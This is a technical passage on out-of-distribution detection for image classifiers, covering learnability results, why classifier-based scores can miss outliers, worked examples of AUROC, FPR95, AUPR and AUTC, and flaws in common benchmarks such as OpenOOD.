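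Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, worked out more precisely which conditions are sufficient for learning to detect outliers. Under what they call uniform learnability, one can calculate in advance how many training images will achieve a given error. Under non-uniform learnability, the algorithm eventually stops with a good detector, but the number of images it needs has no fixed limit.

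| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution images and outliers do not overlap | No | No |
| A gap of more than a fixed distance τ separates them | Yes | Yes, if the in-distribution images lie in a region of limited size |
| They do not overlap, and one group's density changes smoothly | Yes | Yes, under the same condition |
| They do not overlap, and the in-distribution images fill a convex region (one without dents or holes) | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
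| The same, and the in-distribution images have a continuous density | Yes | No |

If every outlier is farther than τ from every in-distribution image, a simple detector can accept images within τ of a training image and flag the rest. It never accepts an outlier, and it wrongly flags fewer in-distribution images as the training set grows. This detector is the nearest-neighbour score with k = 1 and a threshold of −τ, so the theory gives some support to a method already in use.

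Digital images always meet the limited-size condition because their pixel values have a fixed range. But the number of training images needed to cover that range can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, so the guarantee has little practical use for raw pixels. Training images may form compact groups in a network's feature space that are easier to cover, but the gap then depends on what the network has learned. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because real images and common test sets have favourable properties that the worst cases lack.

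### The argument that classifiers measure the wrong thing

Li and colleagues argue that a classifier trained only on known classes is the wrong basis for outlier detection, regardless of the score used. The MSP and similar scores measure uncertainty about which known class is correct, and distance scores measure how unusual an image's features are. Neither measures the probability that the image came from another distribution. Training a network to tell cars from trucks doesn't require it to learn features that separate both from dogs, so it may confidently label a dog as a truck.

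In one experiment, a ResNet-18 learned to classify three CIFAR-10 classes (airplane, cat and truck) with about 95% accuracy. With dogs as outliers, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance, because the features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats.

Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier directly on the features of both ImageNet images and outliers to find out how much such overlap matters in larger networks. They call it an oracle because a real detector would not have the outliers in advance. Even the oracle made mistakes on difficult outliers. With features from the largest network, a version of DINOv2 pretrained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC against the ImageNet-OOD dataset was below 95%. They call this error irreducible, which is slightly too strong, since a non-linear classifier might separate the same features better.

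Existing scores did worse than the oracle, partly because they give weight to features that don't help. Li and colleagues restricted the Mahalanobis score to the combinations of features that worked best for a given outlier dataset, which raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. However, the best selection for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals, so a designer who doesn't know what the outliers will be can't tell which features to keep.

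Scores based on logits failed in both directions:

- Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so uncertainty about the label is reasonable. The AUROC for separating these photographs from ImageNet-OOD was only about 60%.
- On pictures of striped textures, the networks were as confident as on in-distribution images, and the AUROC was near chance.
- Across 14 networks and several outlier datasets, a threshold that accepted 95% of in-distribution images also accepted more than 60% of the outliers on average.

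Adding the logit-based MSP to the feature-based Mahalanobis score helped some networks detect texture images but gave no clear advantage on other outliers.

Ensembles, which measure how much the predictions of several networks disagree, have a different weakness. The disagreement reflects uncertainty from limited training data, so it shrinks as the number of training images grows, while outliers remain just as common. In a small test by Li and colleagues with three classes, an approximate Bayesian method based on the same idea detected outliers less well as training data increased, until it was about as good as a single ordinary network.

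Modelling the in-distribution images directly and flagging any image with a low probability density is not necessarily a better solution. Li and colleagues give a simple counterexample in which in-distribution values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and outliers follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the in-distribution values gives equal scores to −1 and 1, although 1 is much more likely to be an outlier, and its AUROC is 85.5%. A badly wrong model, centred far below zero, gives higher scores to smaller values and reaches 92.1%.

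The best possible score compares two densities:

outlier score = density of x among outliers ÷ density of x among in-distribution images

In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) derive this from the Neyman–Pearson lemma. For any given rate of false alarms, no other score catches more outliers. In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang and Wischik also argue that such a ratio is the principled choice. The ratio does not involve the classifier's labels, which supports Li and colleagues' main point. The problem has no easy solution because computing the ratio requires knowing how the outliers are distributed.

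### How far the argument reaches

A score that measures the wrong quantity can still be useful if that quantity is usually low for outliers. Pearce and colleagues use their filter to explain why this often happens, and their experiments also show the overlap between features that Li and colleagues describe as a limit. The two studies differ mainly in emphasis. Li and colleagues accept that existing methods can do reasonably well on standard test sets and that pretraining on many classes generally helps. Their example of dogs and cats is also unusually hard, because a network that only has to separate cats from airplanes and trucks needs few features specific to cats.

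The logits may also contain more information than the usual scores use. *Mining the Shadows* (2026) examines outliers that score highly for one class and finds that their remaining logits still follow a distinctive pattern. For example, a real automobile might also get a fairly high logit for "truck", while an apple mistaken for an automobile might not. The paper explains the pattern with a theoretical model in which outliers share local details with one known class but not its overall structure. Where that assumption holds, a score that uses the order of all the logits could detect outliers that the MSP misses. It would not help if an outlier had the same features as an image from a known class, because their logits would also be the same.

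Some apparent detection failures come from flaws in the test. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found that one benchmark had included a class from the training data among its outliers. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%. The paper describes its result as complementary to Li and colleagues' argument, and also finds a gap between ordinary detectors and an oracle that has access to the outliers.

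The argument also depends on the detector's purpose. Li and colleagues count it as a failure when a score flags an ImageNet photograph of several objects, because the photograph is in-distribution. But a user who wants only reliable labels may be right to pass that photograph to a person. Paplhám and colleagues note that the density ratio is no longer the best score when the aim is both to catch outliers and to avoid the classifier's mistakes.

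Paplhám and colleagues also measured how much this choice of aim matters, using CIFAR-10 test images each labelled by about fifty people. They ranked fourteen methods of estimating the network's uncertainty by how well they detected outliers, and again by how well they identified images on which the network did worse than the best possible classifier would. The rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.18 with CIFAR-100 as the outliers and 0.04 with outliers that differed more from CIFAR-10. A method chosen for its high AUROC on outliers may therefore be poor at finding avoidable mistakes on the ten known classes.

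## How AUROC is calculated and what it leaves out

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of outliers a detector catches against the share of in-distribution images it wrongly flags.

### Drawing the curve

Suppose a classifier's confidence is 0.99, 0.97, 0.90 and 0.60 on four in-distribution images, and 0.95, 0.70 and 0.55 on three outliers. A detector flags every image whose confidence is below a threshold. Two rates describe the result:

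true positive rate (TPR) = outliers flagged ÷ all outliers

false positive rate (FPR) = in-distribution images flagged ÷ all in-distribution images

"Positive" here means outlier, so a false positive is a false alarm. As the threshold rises, the detector flags the seven images one by one, starting with the lowest confidence:

| Threshold just above | Newly flagged image | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
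| 0.55 | outlier | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.60 | in-distribution | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 0.70 | outlier | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| 0.90 | in-distribution | 2/3 | 2/4 |
| 0.95 | outlier | 1 | 2/4 |
| 0.97 | in-distribution | 1 | 3/4 |
| 0.99 | in-distribution | 1 | 1 |

The ROC curve plots the TPR on the vertical axis against the FPR on the horizontal axis. It rises by 1/3 at each outlier and moves right by 1/4 at each in-distribution image. The four moves to the right divide the area under the curve into columns 1/4 wide, with heights of 1/3, 2/3, 1 and 1. The area is (1/3 + 2/3 + 1 + 1) ÷ 4 = 0.75, so the AUROC is 75%.

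Each column belongs to one in-distribution image, and its height is the share of outliers with lower confidence than that image. The image at 0.60 ranks above one outlier, the image at 0.90 ranks above two, and the other two images rank above all three. That makes 9 correctly ordered pairs out of 12, or 75% again. The same argument works for any number of images, so the AUROC is always the chance that a random in-distribution image has higher confidence than a random outlier.

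Ties count half, as in the formula that *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) gives:

AUROC = probability of the correct order + ½ × probability of a tie

If the outlier at 0.95 had a confidence of 0.90 instead, it would tie with an in-distribution image. The curve would then move up and right in one diagonal step, and the AUROC would be 9.5 ÷ 12 = 79%. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) describes two other conventions, which would count the tie as fully right (83%) or fully wrong (75%). The choice of convention can matter for the maximum softmax probability (MSP), because computers round probabilities very close to 1 to exactly 1, which can create ties.

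### What AUROC ignores

Hendrycks and Gimpel chose AUROC because accuracy can be misleading for detectors. If one image in 1,000 is an outlier, a detector that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate, but its AUROC is only 50% if it gives every image the same score.

AUROC also needs no threshold, so researchers can compare scores before anyone decides how many false alarms are acceptable. But a detector in use has a threshold, while AUROC covers the whole range of false positive rates, including rates above 50%, which few users would tolerate.

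AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so researchers can use it to compare scores on different scales, such as a probability and a distance, but it does not measure how far apart the two groups are. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, simulated detectors that all had a perfect AUROC. One left a wide gap between the two groups, so many thresholds would separate them, while another left so small a gap that a slightly wrong threshold would cause many errors.

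### When outliers are rare

AUROC does not depend on how common outliers are, because it compares a random outlier with a random normal image. This lets researchers compare results from test sets with different proportions of outliers. However, the usefulness of flagging an image as an outlier depends heavily on that proportion.

Suppose a detector catches 95% of outliers and falsely flags 10% of normal images. Among 100,000 images with 100 outliers, it raises 95 true alarms and 9,990 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are right. If half the images were outliers, it would raise 47,500 true alarms and 5,000 false ones, and 90% would be right. Its AUROC is 92.5% in both cases, if straight lines join its point on the ROC plot to the bottom-left and top-right corners. On Hendrycks and Gimpel's rough scale, which they call debatable, anything above 90% is excellent.

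The share of alarms that are right is the precision. With π as the proportion of outliers, it is:

precision = π × TPR ÷ [π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR]

*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) applies this formula to detectors of AI-generated images. If 1% of images were AI-generated, 57% of one detector's alarms would be correct, compared with 13% for an ensemble of detectors. The ensemble's false positive rate was 9.4 times as high as the single detector's.

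In the example with 100 outliers, the false positive rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.1% for half the alarms to be correct. Such a low rate is hard to measure on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, because 0.1% is only ten false alarms, and chance could easily make it six or fourteen.

### Equal areas, different curves

Two detectors can have the same AUROC but differ greatly at low false positive rates. Suppose each detector's confidence scores are normally distributed within each group, with a mean of 3 for in-distribution images and 0 for outliers. Detector A's scores have a standard deviation of 2 on in-distribution images and 1 on outliers. For detector B, the standard deviations are 1 and 2 respectively. Both detectors have an AUROC of 91%.

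| False positive rate | Outliers caught by A | Outliers caught by B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 63% |
| 5% | 39% | 75% |
| 10% | 67% | 80% |
| 25% | 95% | 88% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 93% |

At a false positive rate of 1%, both detectors would raise 999 false alarms among the 100,000 images, but A would catch 5 of the 100 outliers and B would catch 63. B is better for someone who can check only a few alarms, while A is better when missing an outlier is so harmful that a false positive rate of 25% is acceptable.

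This conflict arises only because the two curves cross. If one curve is above another everywhere, its detector catches more outliers at every false positive rate, no matter how common outliers are.

Saito and Rehmsmeier describe two alternatives to the ordinary ROC plot. The concentrated ROC curve stretches the horizontal axis at low false positive rates. With one common setting, rates from 0% to 10% take up half the axis, so they account for half the possible area. Cost curves show the expected cost of a detector's mistakes for different proportions of outliers and different costs for each kind of error.

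### Two meanings of FPR95

FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%. Unlike AUROC, it describes a single threshold, and lower is better. Its meaning depends on which class counts as positive:

- If outliers are positive, the detector catches 95% of outliers, and FPR95 is the share of in-distribution images it wrongly flags.
- If in-distribution images are positive, the detector accepts 95% of them, and FPR95 is the share of outliers it misses.

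Detector A has an FPR95 of 25% when outliers are the positive class and 61% when inliers are. For detector B, the values are 61% and 25%, so which detector looks better depends on the choice of positive class. AUROC is the same either way, because swapping the classes and reversing the scores keeps every correctly ranked pair correctly ranked.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found both definitions in the literature, and some papers that did not state which they used. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) and Zhang and colleagues treat outliers as positive, while *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) treats in-distribution images as positive. Stating the positive class does not always make clear how FPR95 was calculated. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark of medical images, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* both call outliers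 positive but set the FPR95 threshold so that the detector correctly identifies 95% of in-distribution inputs as in-distribution. A paper can avoid the ambiguity by giving both rates in words, such as "misses 40% of outliers at a false alarm rate of 5%".

A difference can also look much larger in FPR95 than in AUROC. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) measures how much the usual tests overstate detectors' performance on held-out outliers. The detectors' ranking by this overstatement was the same in both metrics, but some gaps were far wider in FPR95. On ImageNet, one detector missed 5% of outliers in the usual test and 35% of held-out outliers.

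### Precision and recall

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) takes the proportion of outliers into account. The curve plots precision against recall, which is another name for the true positive rate. A common way to calculate the area is:

AUPR = sum of (increase in recall × precision at that point)

In the example with seven images, the detector flags the three outliers first, third and fifth. Its precision at those points is 1/1, 2/3 and 3/5, and each outlier adds a third to the recall. The AUPR is therefore (1 + 0.67 + 0.60) ÷ 3 = 76%. With ten copies of each in-distribution image, the AUROC would still be 75%, but the AUPR would fall to 43%.

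A random score has an AUPR equal to the proportion of positives, which is 43% for the original seven images and 7% with the copies. An AUPR is therefore hard to interpret without knowing that proportion. The AUPR also depends on which class is treated as positive. If in-distribution images are positive, the AUPR for the seven images is 85%.

*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* recommends AUPR when outliers are rare, and uses one outlier for every five in-distribution images. Outliers are much rarer in the example with 100,000 images, at one in 1,000, so the paper's AUPR values would not apply to it.

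In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reject the common claim that AUPR is generally the better measure when positives are rare. They prove that swapping two adjacent images that are in the wrong order raises the AUROC by the same amount wherever they are in the ranking, but raises the AUPR more if they are near the top, among the images ranked most suspicious.

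Ranked from most to least suspicious, the seven images are outlier, normal, outlier, normal, outlier, normal, normal. Swapping the second and third images raises the AUROC from 75% to 83%, and so does swapping the fourth and fifth instead. The AUPR rises from 76% to 87% with the first swap but only to 81% with the second. AUPR therefore suits a user who checks only the most suspicious images. It is less suitable where missing an outlier does serious harm, because mistakes further down the list then matter more.

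McDermott and colleagues also warn that AUPR can favour groups in which positives are common. In one simulation, positives made up 5% of one group and 1% of another. Choosing changes by AUPR mainly improved the ranking within the first group, and in a more realistic version it worsened the ranking within the second. On real data, the effect was clear only where the groups' positive rates differed widely. For images, the groups could be two cameras, one of which captures outliers far more often.

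This is consistent with Saito and Rehmsmeier's main point that precision measures how far users can trust an alarm. If two detectors catch the same share of outliers, the one with fewer false alarms has higher precision at any proportion of outliers. Users need to know the proportion to predict how good the alarms will be, but the proportion alone does not make AUPR the right way to choose between detectors.

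### How uncertain an AUROC is

An AUROC compares a huge number of pairs, but the pairs are not independent. With 9,000 images in each group there are 81 million pairs, and one unusual image affects 9,000 of them. If A is the AUROC and n is the number of images in the smaller group, then:

standard error ≤ √(A × (1 − A) ÷ n)

For an AUROC of 88%, the standard error is at most 0.34 percentage points if the smaller group has 9,000 images, but it can be up to 3.2 points if that group has only 100.

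The bootstrap gives a more exact estimate. It randomly resamples the in-distribution test images and the outliers separately, allowing repeats, and recalculates the AUROC. After about 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form an approximate 95% confidence interval. To compare two scores, one should use the same resampled images for both and look at the difference between their AUROCs, because the same images tend to be difficult for both.

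A bootstrap on one trained network does not measure how much AUROC varies between training runs. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 three times and tested it on near outliers, which resemble the training images. The average AUROC was 88.0% for the MSP, with a standard deviation of 0.25 points between runs, and 82.9% for ODIN, with a standard deviation of 1.85 points. Three runs give only a rough idea of this variation, but for ODIN it is clearly larger than the sampling error.

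Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, propose a cautious version of AUROC for safety-critical uses. Because the false positive rate measured on a finite set of in-distribution images can be lower than the true rate, they replace it with a higher rate at every threshold and redraw the ROC curve. They choose the higher rates so that, with 99% probability, none of them is below the true rate. On near outliers for CIFAR-10, this lowered the AUROC from 87.7% to 86.6% for the MSP and from 90.7% to 89.7% for the nearest-neighbour score.

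Seven of the 18 methods in that comparison had ordinary AUROCs between 86.4% and 87.7%, a range not much wider than the correction. Their differences can still be meaningful, because every method was tested on the same images and the correction lowered all their scores by similar amounts. The corrected AUROC is a cautious bound on performance, not a more accurate estimate. It accounts only for chance variation in the in-distribution images, not for the choice of outliers or the randomness of training.

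Results also depend on how researchers divide the data. Urrea-Castaño, Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues (2025), in *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework*, propose repeating the test over several divisions. They divide in-distribution images so that each part has the same mix of classes, but put all outliers of the same class in one part. If a detector trains on sample outliers, the outliers in the test then come from different classes.

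### Averaging or pooling outlier sets

Researchers usually test a detector on several outlier datasets. They can calculate an AUROC for each dataset and average the results, or pool all the outliers and calculate a single AUROC. Zhang and colleagues average the results separately for near and far outliers. Pooling lets large datasets dominate the result because each outlier counts equally, whereas averaging gives every dataset the same weight.

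Hendrycks and Gimpel report pooled results alongside separate ones. Their CIFAR-100 classifier had an AUROC of 91% on scenes and 88% on Gaussian noise. The pooled figure was 90%, rather than the plain average of 89.5%, because there were about twice as many scenes as noise images.

Pooling affects AUPR differently because it also changes the proportion of outliers. With in-distribution images as the positive class, the same classifier had an AUPR of 83% on scenes and 92% on noise, but only 81% on the pooled set.

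FPR95 has a further problem when outliers are the positive class, because each outlier dataset then has its own threshold, set to catch 95% of its images. An average over datasets therefore combines results from several thresholds, although a detector in use has only one. Pooling the outliers gives a single threshold, but it still depends on outliers that nobody would have in advance.

### Measures that include the threshold

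Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), which rewards a wide gap between the two groups. It uses outlier scores from 0 to 1, where higher means more likely to be an outlier. One curve shows the false positive rate at each threshold, and another shows the false negative rate (FNR), the share of outliers missed. The AUTC is the average of the two areas:

AUTC = (area under the FPR curve + area under the FNR curve) ÷ 2

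A perfect detector with complete separation has an AUTC of 0, and a random one has 50%. The formula has a simpler equivalent. The area under the FPR curve equals the average score of the in-distribution images, and the area under the FNR curve equals one minus the average score of the outliers. Therefore:

AUTC = [1 − (average score of outliers − average score of in-distribution images)] ÷ 2

If the outlier score is one minus the confidence, the outliers among the seven images have an average score of 0.27 and the in-distribution images have an average of 0.13, which gives an AUTC of 43%.

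Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tried the measure on two CIFAR-10 detectors, ODIN and SNGP. SNGP is a network designed to preserve distances between images. The last column uses one threshold per detector, at which the detector falsely flags 5% of CIFAR-10 test images as outliers.

| Outliers | Detector | AUROC | AUTC | Outliers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | ODIN | 99.1% | 33.6% | 4.3% |
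| Tiny ImageNet | SNGP | 97.4% | 26.4% | 14.1% |
| LSUN scenes | ODIN | 97.9% | 35.2% | 11.4% |
| LSUN scenes | SNGP | 99.1% | 16.1% | 5.0% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | ODIN | 89.9% | 40.4% | 50.9% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | SNGP | 99.1% | 18.3% | 5.0% |

On Tiny ImageNet, ODIN does better than SNGP on AUROC but worse on AUTC. SNGP's average scores for the two groups are farther apart, but it misses three times as many outliers as ODIN at this threshold. AUTC is a poor substitute for AUROC because it reflects the difference between averages, which does not show how much the groups overlap. AUTC also changes when the scores are rescaled, even if rescaling the threshold to match would leave every decision the same. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity and present AUTC as an addition to existing measures.

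Their advice on thresholds is probably more useful than the new measure. They recommend choosing one threshold, from either in-distribution images or separate validation outliers, and using it for every outlier dataset. In the last column of the table, where this rule is applied, an ODIN detector that catches nearly all Tiny ImageNet outliers misses half of the house numbers. When they instead set the threshold using CIFAR-100 as validation outliers, ODIN missed only 17% of the house numbers, but its false positive rate rose to 19.6%.

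Later work has added measures without replacing AUROC. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), a study of arc welding, describes AUTC alongside AUROC and FPR95. *OpenMIBOOD* takes the harmonic mean of the AUPRs for the two choices of positive class, which stays low if either AUPR is low. Programs that locate objects within an image need other measures. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) points out that neither AUROC nor FPR95 shows whether such a program has overlooked an unknown object entirely, and adds measures such as precision in detecting unknown objects.

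## How the choice of outlier images changes the result

The AUROC for outlier detection depends on the in-distribution images and the outliers as well as the classifier. Changing only the outliers can lower it from nearly perfect to chance level. The next table shows this for ordinary ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The figures come from the supplement to *RankOOD* (2026), which lists results for more than 30 methods on each outlier set. The last column shows a version of the Mahalanobis score that uses features from several layers of the network.

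| Outliers | MSP | ODIN | Nearest neighbour | Multi-layer Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 87.2% | 82.2% | 89.7% | 61.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 88.9% | 83.6% | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 92.6% | 95.2% | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 91.5% | 84.6% | 92.7% | 66.6% |
| Textures | 89.9% | 86.9% | 93.2% | 77.4% |
| Scenes (Places365) | 88.9% | 85.1% | 91.8% | 52.5% |

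The multi-layer score separates MNIST digits from CIFAR-10 images almost perfectly but barely beats chance on scenes. The digits are white strokes on a black background, so the network's early layers, which respond to simple patterns such as edges, can probably distinguish them from photographs regardless of what the images show.

ODIN beats the MSP by almost three points on MNIST but does worse on the other five sets, so a paper that tested only on MNIST could report that ODIN is better. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) observe in *OpenOOD* that some papers have reported results only on datasets that suit their method.

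The AUROC also changes when two datasets swap roles. With the MSP, it is 87.2% when CIFAR-10 classifiers detect CIFAR-100 images, but 78.5% when CIFAR-100 classifiers detect CIFAR-10 images. The narrow classes of CIFAR-100 cover much of what the broader CIFAR-10 classes contain, so many CIFAR-10 images resemble the images a CIFAR-100 classifier was trained on. CIFAR-100 is also harder to classify, with a clean accuracy of 77% compared with 95% for CIFAR-10, so more of its own test images get low confidence.

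### The usual outlier sets

Early tests often used synthetic noise, which is easy to generate but unlike most images a classifier will meet. Most outliers now come from datasets that researchers built for other purposes:

- SVHN has photographs of house numbers, and MNIST has handwritten digits.
- Textures has 5,640 photographs in 47 categories, such as "striped".
- LSUN and Places365 show scenes. The Places365 test set has about 36,500 images.
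- CIFAR-100 has 100 classes with 600 images each, in the same size as CIFAR-10 and from the same source, 80 Million Tiny Images.
- Tiny ImageNet has 200 ImageNet classes, with the photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

Zhang and colleagues compared the test set-ups of more than 100 papers and found no consistent choice of outlier image sets, so their results are hard to compare. Some of the tests had also become too easy. Yang and colleagues note scores above 99% on some of them, where a rise from 99.2% to 99.4% does little to show which method is better.

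### Near and far outliers in OpenOOD

OpenOOD is a test suite that fixes these choices. For CIFAR-10, version 1.5 works as follows:

1. The classifier, a ResNet-18, trains on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images.
2. Of the 10,000 test images, 1,000 serve for choosing a method's settings and 9,000 for the test.
3. The near outliers are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The far outliers are MNIST, SVHN, Textures and Places365.
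4. The outliers for choosing settings are 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 classes that do not appear in the test.
5. The result is the average AUROC within each group, over three training runs.

Yang and colleagues define near outliers as images that differ from the training images only in what they show, while far outliers also differ clearly in style. CIFAR-100 fits the definition of near outliers well because its images come from the same source as CIFAR-10's. It includes pickup trucks, which CIFAR-10 leaves out.

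Near outliers are not always harder to detect than far ones. In the table above, Places365, a far set, is about as hard as Tiny ImageNet, a near one, for both the MSP and the nearest-neighbour score. For CIFAR-100 classifiers, the MSP has an AUROC of 80.3% on near outliers and only 77.8% on far ones. The near and far averages are therefore better read as results on two kinds of content than as results on a hard test and an easy one.

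For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues grouped the outlier datasets by how well existing detectors did on them, because with 1,000 varied classes they found it hard to say which outliers resemble the known classes. Near outliers are therefore harder than far ones on ImageNet partly because of how the groups were chosen.

Choosing a method's settings on separate outlier images prevents the method from being adjusted to the test images. But the separate images come from Tiny ImageNet, so the settings may suit that dataset better than the others. The original OpenOOD used Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, in its far group where version 1.5 uses SVHN, so the two versions' far averages are not comparable.

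### No method wins everywhere

The next table gives some of Zhang and colleagues' results. ViM adds to the logits a measure of how far an image's features depart from the patterns in the training features. ASH removes most of the values in a late layer before computing the logits. Both work with an ordinary network, whereas LogitNorm changes the training so that the network's logits always have the same overall size.

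| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ViM | 88.7% | 93.5% | 72.1% | 92.7% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 95.7% |
| LogitNorm | 92.3% | 96.7% | 74.6% | 91.5% |
| Outlier exposure | 94.8% | 96.0% | not tested | not tested |

ASH has the highest scores on ImageNet but falls more than 12 points below the MSP on CIFAR-10. Among methods for ordinary networks, the nearest-neighbour score does best on near outliers for CIFAR-10 but does worse than the MSP on near outliers for ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues found no method that did best on all their tests. Methods that change the training tended to do best on CIFAR-10, and scores computed from ordinary networks did best on ImageNet.

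Outlier exposure, which trains the network to be unsure about sample outliers, has the highest average AUROC on the near outlier sets for CIFAR-10. It scores 99.1% on Tiny ImageNet but 90.5% on CIFAR-100, where LogitNorm reaches 91.0% without any sample outliers. The sample outliers came from 597 ImageNet classes that are not in Tiny ImageNet, but the photographs in both sets come from the same collection, so the network may have learned to recognise that collection. On MNIST, outlier exposure reached 90.2%, less than the 92.6% of the plain MSP.

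Newer methods have not raised the best CIFAR-10 results. CRAFT, which Karunanayake and colleagues published in 2025, reaches AUROCs of 91.1% on near outliers and 93.9% on far ones. *RankOOD*'s own method reaches 90.2% and 93.2%. Both score lower than LogitNorm, a 2022 method.

*RankOOD* trains the network to rank all the classes in an order typical of the predicted class, and flags images that break this order. It did better on ImageNet-200, a 200-class version of ImageNet, where its AUROC of 85.3% on near outliers was the highest in the comparison, just above outlier exposure's 84.8%. However, its networks trained for 300 to 500 epochs, compared with 100 for the ordinary CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200 networks, and the longer training may account for some of the gain.

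### Outliers that show known classes

Datasets built for other purposes can contain classes that the classifier was trained on. A Tiny ImageNet photograph of a dog is not an outlier for CIFAR-10, so a detector that accepts it is correct. Zhang and colleagues therefore removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365.

A short calculation shows how much such images matter. Suppose that a share r of the supposed outliers shows known classes, and that these images get the same range of confidence scores as real in-distribution images. Their own AUROC is then 50%, and the measured value is:

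measured AUROC = (1 − r) × true AUROC + r × 50%

The 1,203 images are about 12% of the 10,000 Tiny ImageNet test images. With r = 0.12, a true AUROC of 90% would be measured as 85.2%, and even a perfect detector could score at most 94%. For Places365, r is about 0.036 and the maximum is 98.2%. The effect may be smaller in practice, because a dog from another dataset can look unusual enough to lower the classifier's confidence.

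Overlap was a larger problem in tests with ImageNet, which has many more classes. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) examined the usual outlier sets for ImageNet. According to *Decodable but Not Detectable*, it found that more than half the images in some of these sets contained objects from ImageNet classes.

*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that NINCO, a replacement dataset, has 5,879 images from 64 classes, and that its makers inspected each image for known objects. ImageNet-OOD, also selected by hand, is larger, with 31,807 images from 637 classes.

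Bitterwolf and colleagues found that, without the mislabelled outliers, many detectors worked better than earlier results had suggested. They also warn that researchers who use faulty sets may try to correct decisions that were right but counted as failures. However, many combinations of detector and network still failed on very simple test images, and most detectors did not work reliably with every network.

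### Traces of resizing and biased selection

The way researchers prepare outliers can make them too easy to detect. CIFAR-10 classifiers take images of 32 by 32 pixels, so researchers have to shrink larger photographs first. Careless shrinking, such as keeping some pixels and skipping the rest, leaves jagged edges that CIFAR-10 images do not have. A detector can then find the outliers by these edges alone.

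Two early outlier sets, LSUN-R and TIN-R, are resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet and contain obvious traces of this kind. Zhang and colleagues left them out because they make detection trivial, but found that PyTorch-OOD, a software library for outlier detection tests, still included them in 2023.

A dataset's name is not enough to identify a test. ODIN's AUROC on Tiny ImageNet was 99.1% in Humblot-Renaux and colleagues' comparison but 83.6% in OpenOOD v1.5. The networks and settings also differed, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the images.

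Selection can also make a test unfairly hard for one method. ImageNet-O consists of outliers chosen because a ResNet-50 classified them with high confidence, which means the MSP fails on them. A comparison on ImageNet-O therefore puts the MSP at a disadvantage against scores that were not used to select the images.

### Tuning and training on the test outliers

Many detectors have settings, such as ODIN's temperature. Zhang and colleagues report that several papers tuned these settings on the same outliers they later used for the test. The resulting AUROC is too high for the same reason that tuning on a test set inflates accuracy. Users also could not tune a detector this way, because they don't know in advance which outliers will appear.

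When Zhang and colleagues used separate outliers to choose the settings for ODIN, the Mahalanobis score and OpenGAN, all three did worse on CIFAR-10 than the MSP, which has no settings. OpenGAN, which trains a second network to recognise unusual features, had an AUROC of only 54% on near outliers. Other differences from the original experiments may have contributed to these low scores.

Methods that train on sample outliers have a similar problem if the test outliers come from the same classes. The network learns that those classes are "not in the list", and the test becomes ordinary classification. The original OpenOOD had this fault, which version 1.5 corrects with the set of 597 classes. Zhang and colleagues made this set by removing 203 classes related to CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 from the 800 ImageNet classes outside Tiny ImageNet.

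### A trained class among the outliers

The opposite mistake is to label a class as an outlier after the classifier has trained on it. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Vishnu Bindu Balachandran reports finding this mistake in a test with scanned documents. The outliers were memos, chosen because they resemble the other document types. But the network had trained on memos, and the detector had used them as examples of normal documents.

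The detector measured how far each document lay from the normal ones, so it correctly treated memos as familiar. This counted as a failure in the test, so the AUROC was 32.6%. It rose to 91.1% after Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network. The same change also raised the Mahalanobis score from 55.5% to 93.7% and the nearest-neighbour score from 63.4% to 92.4%.

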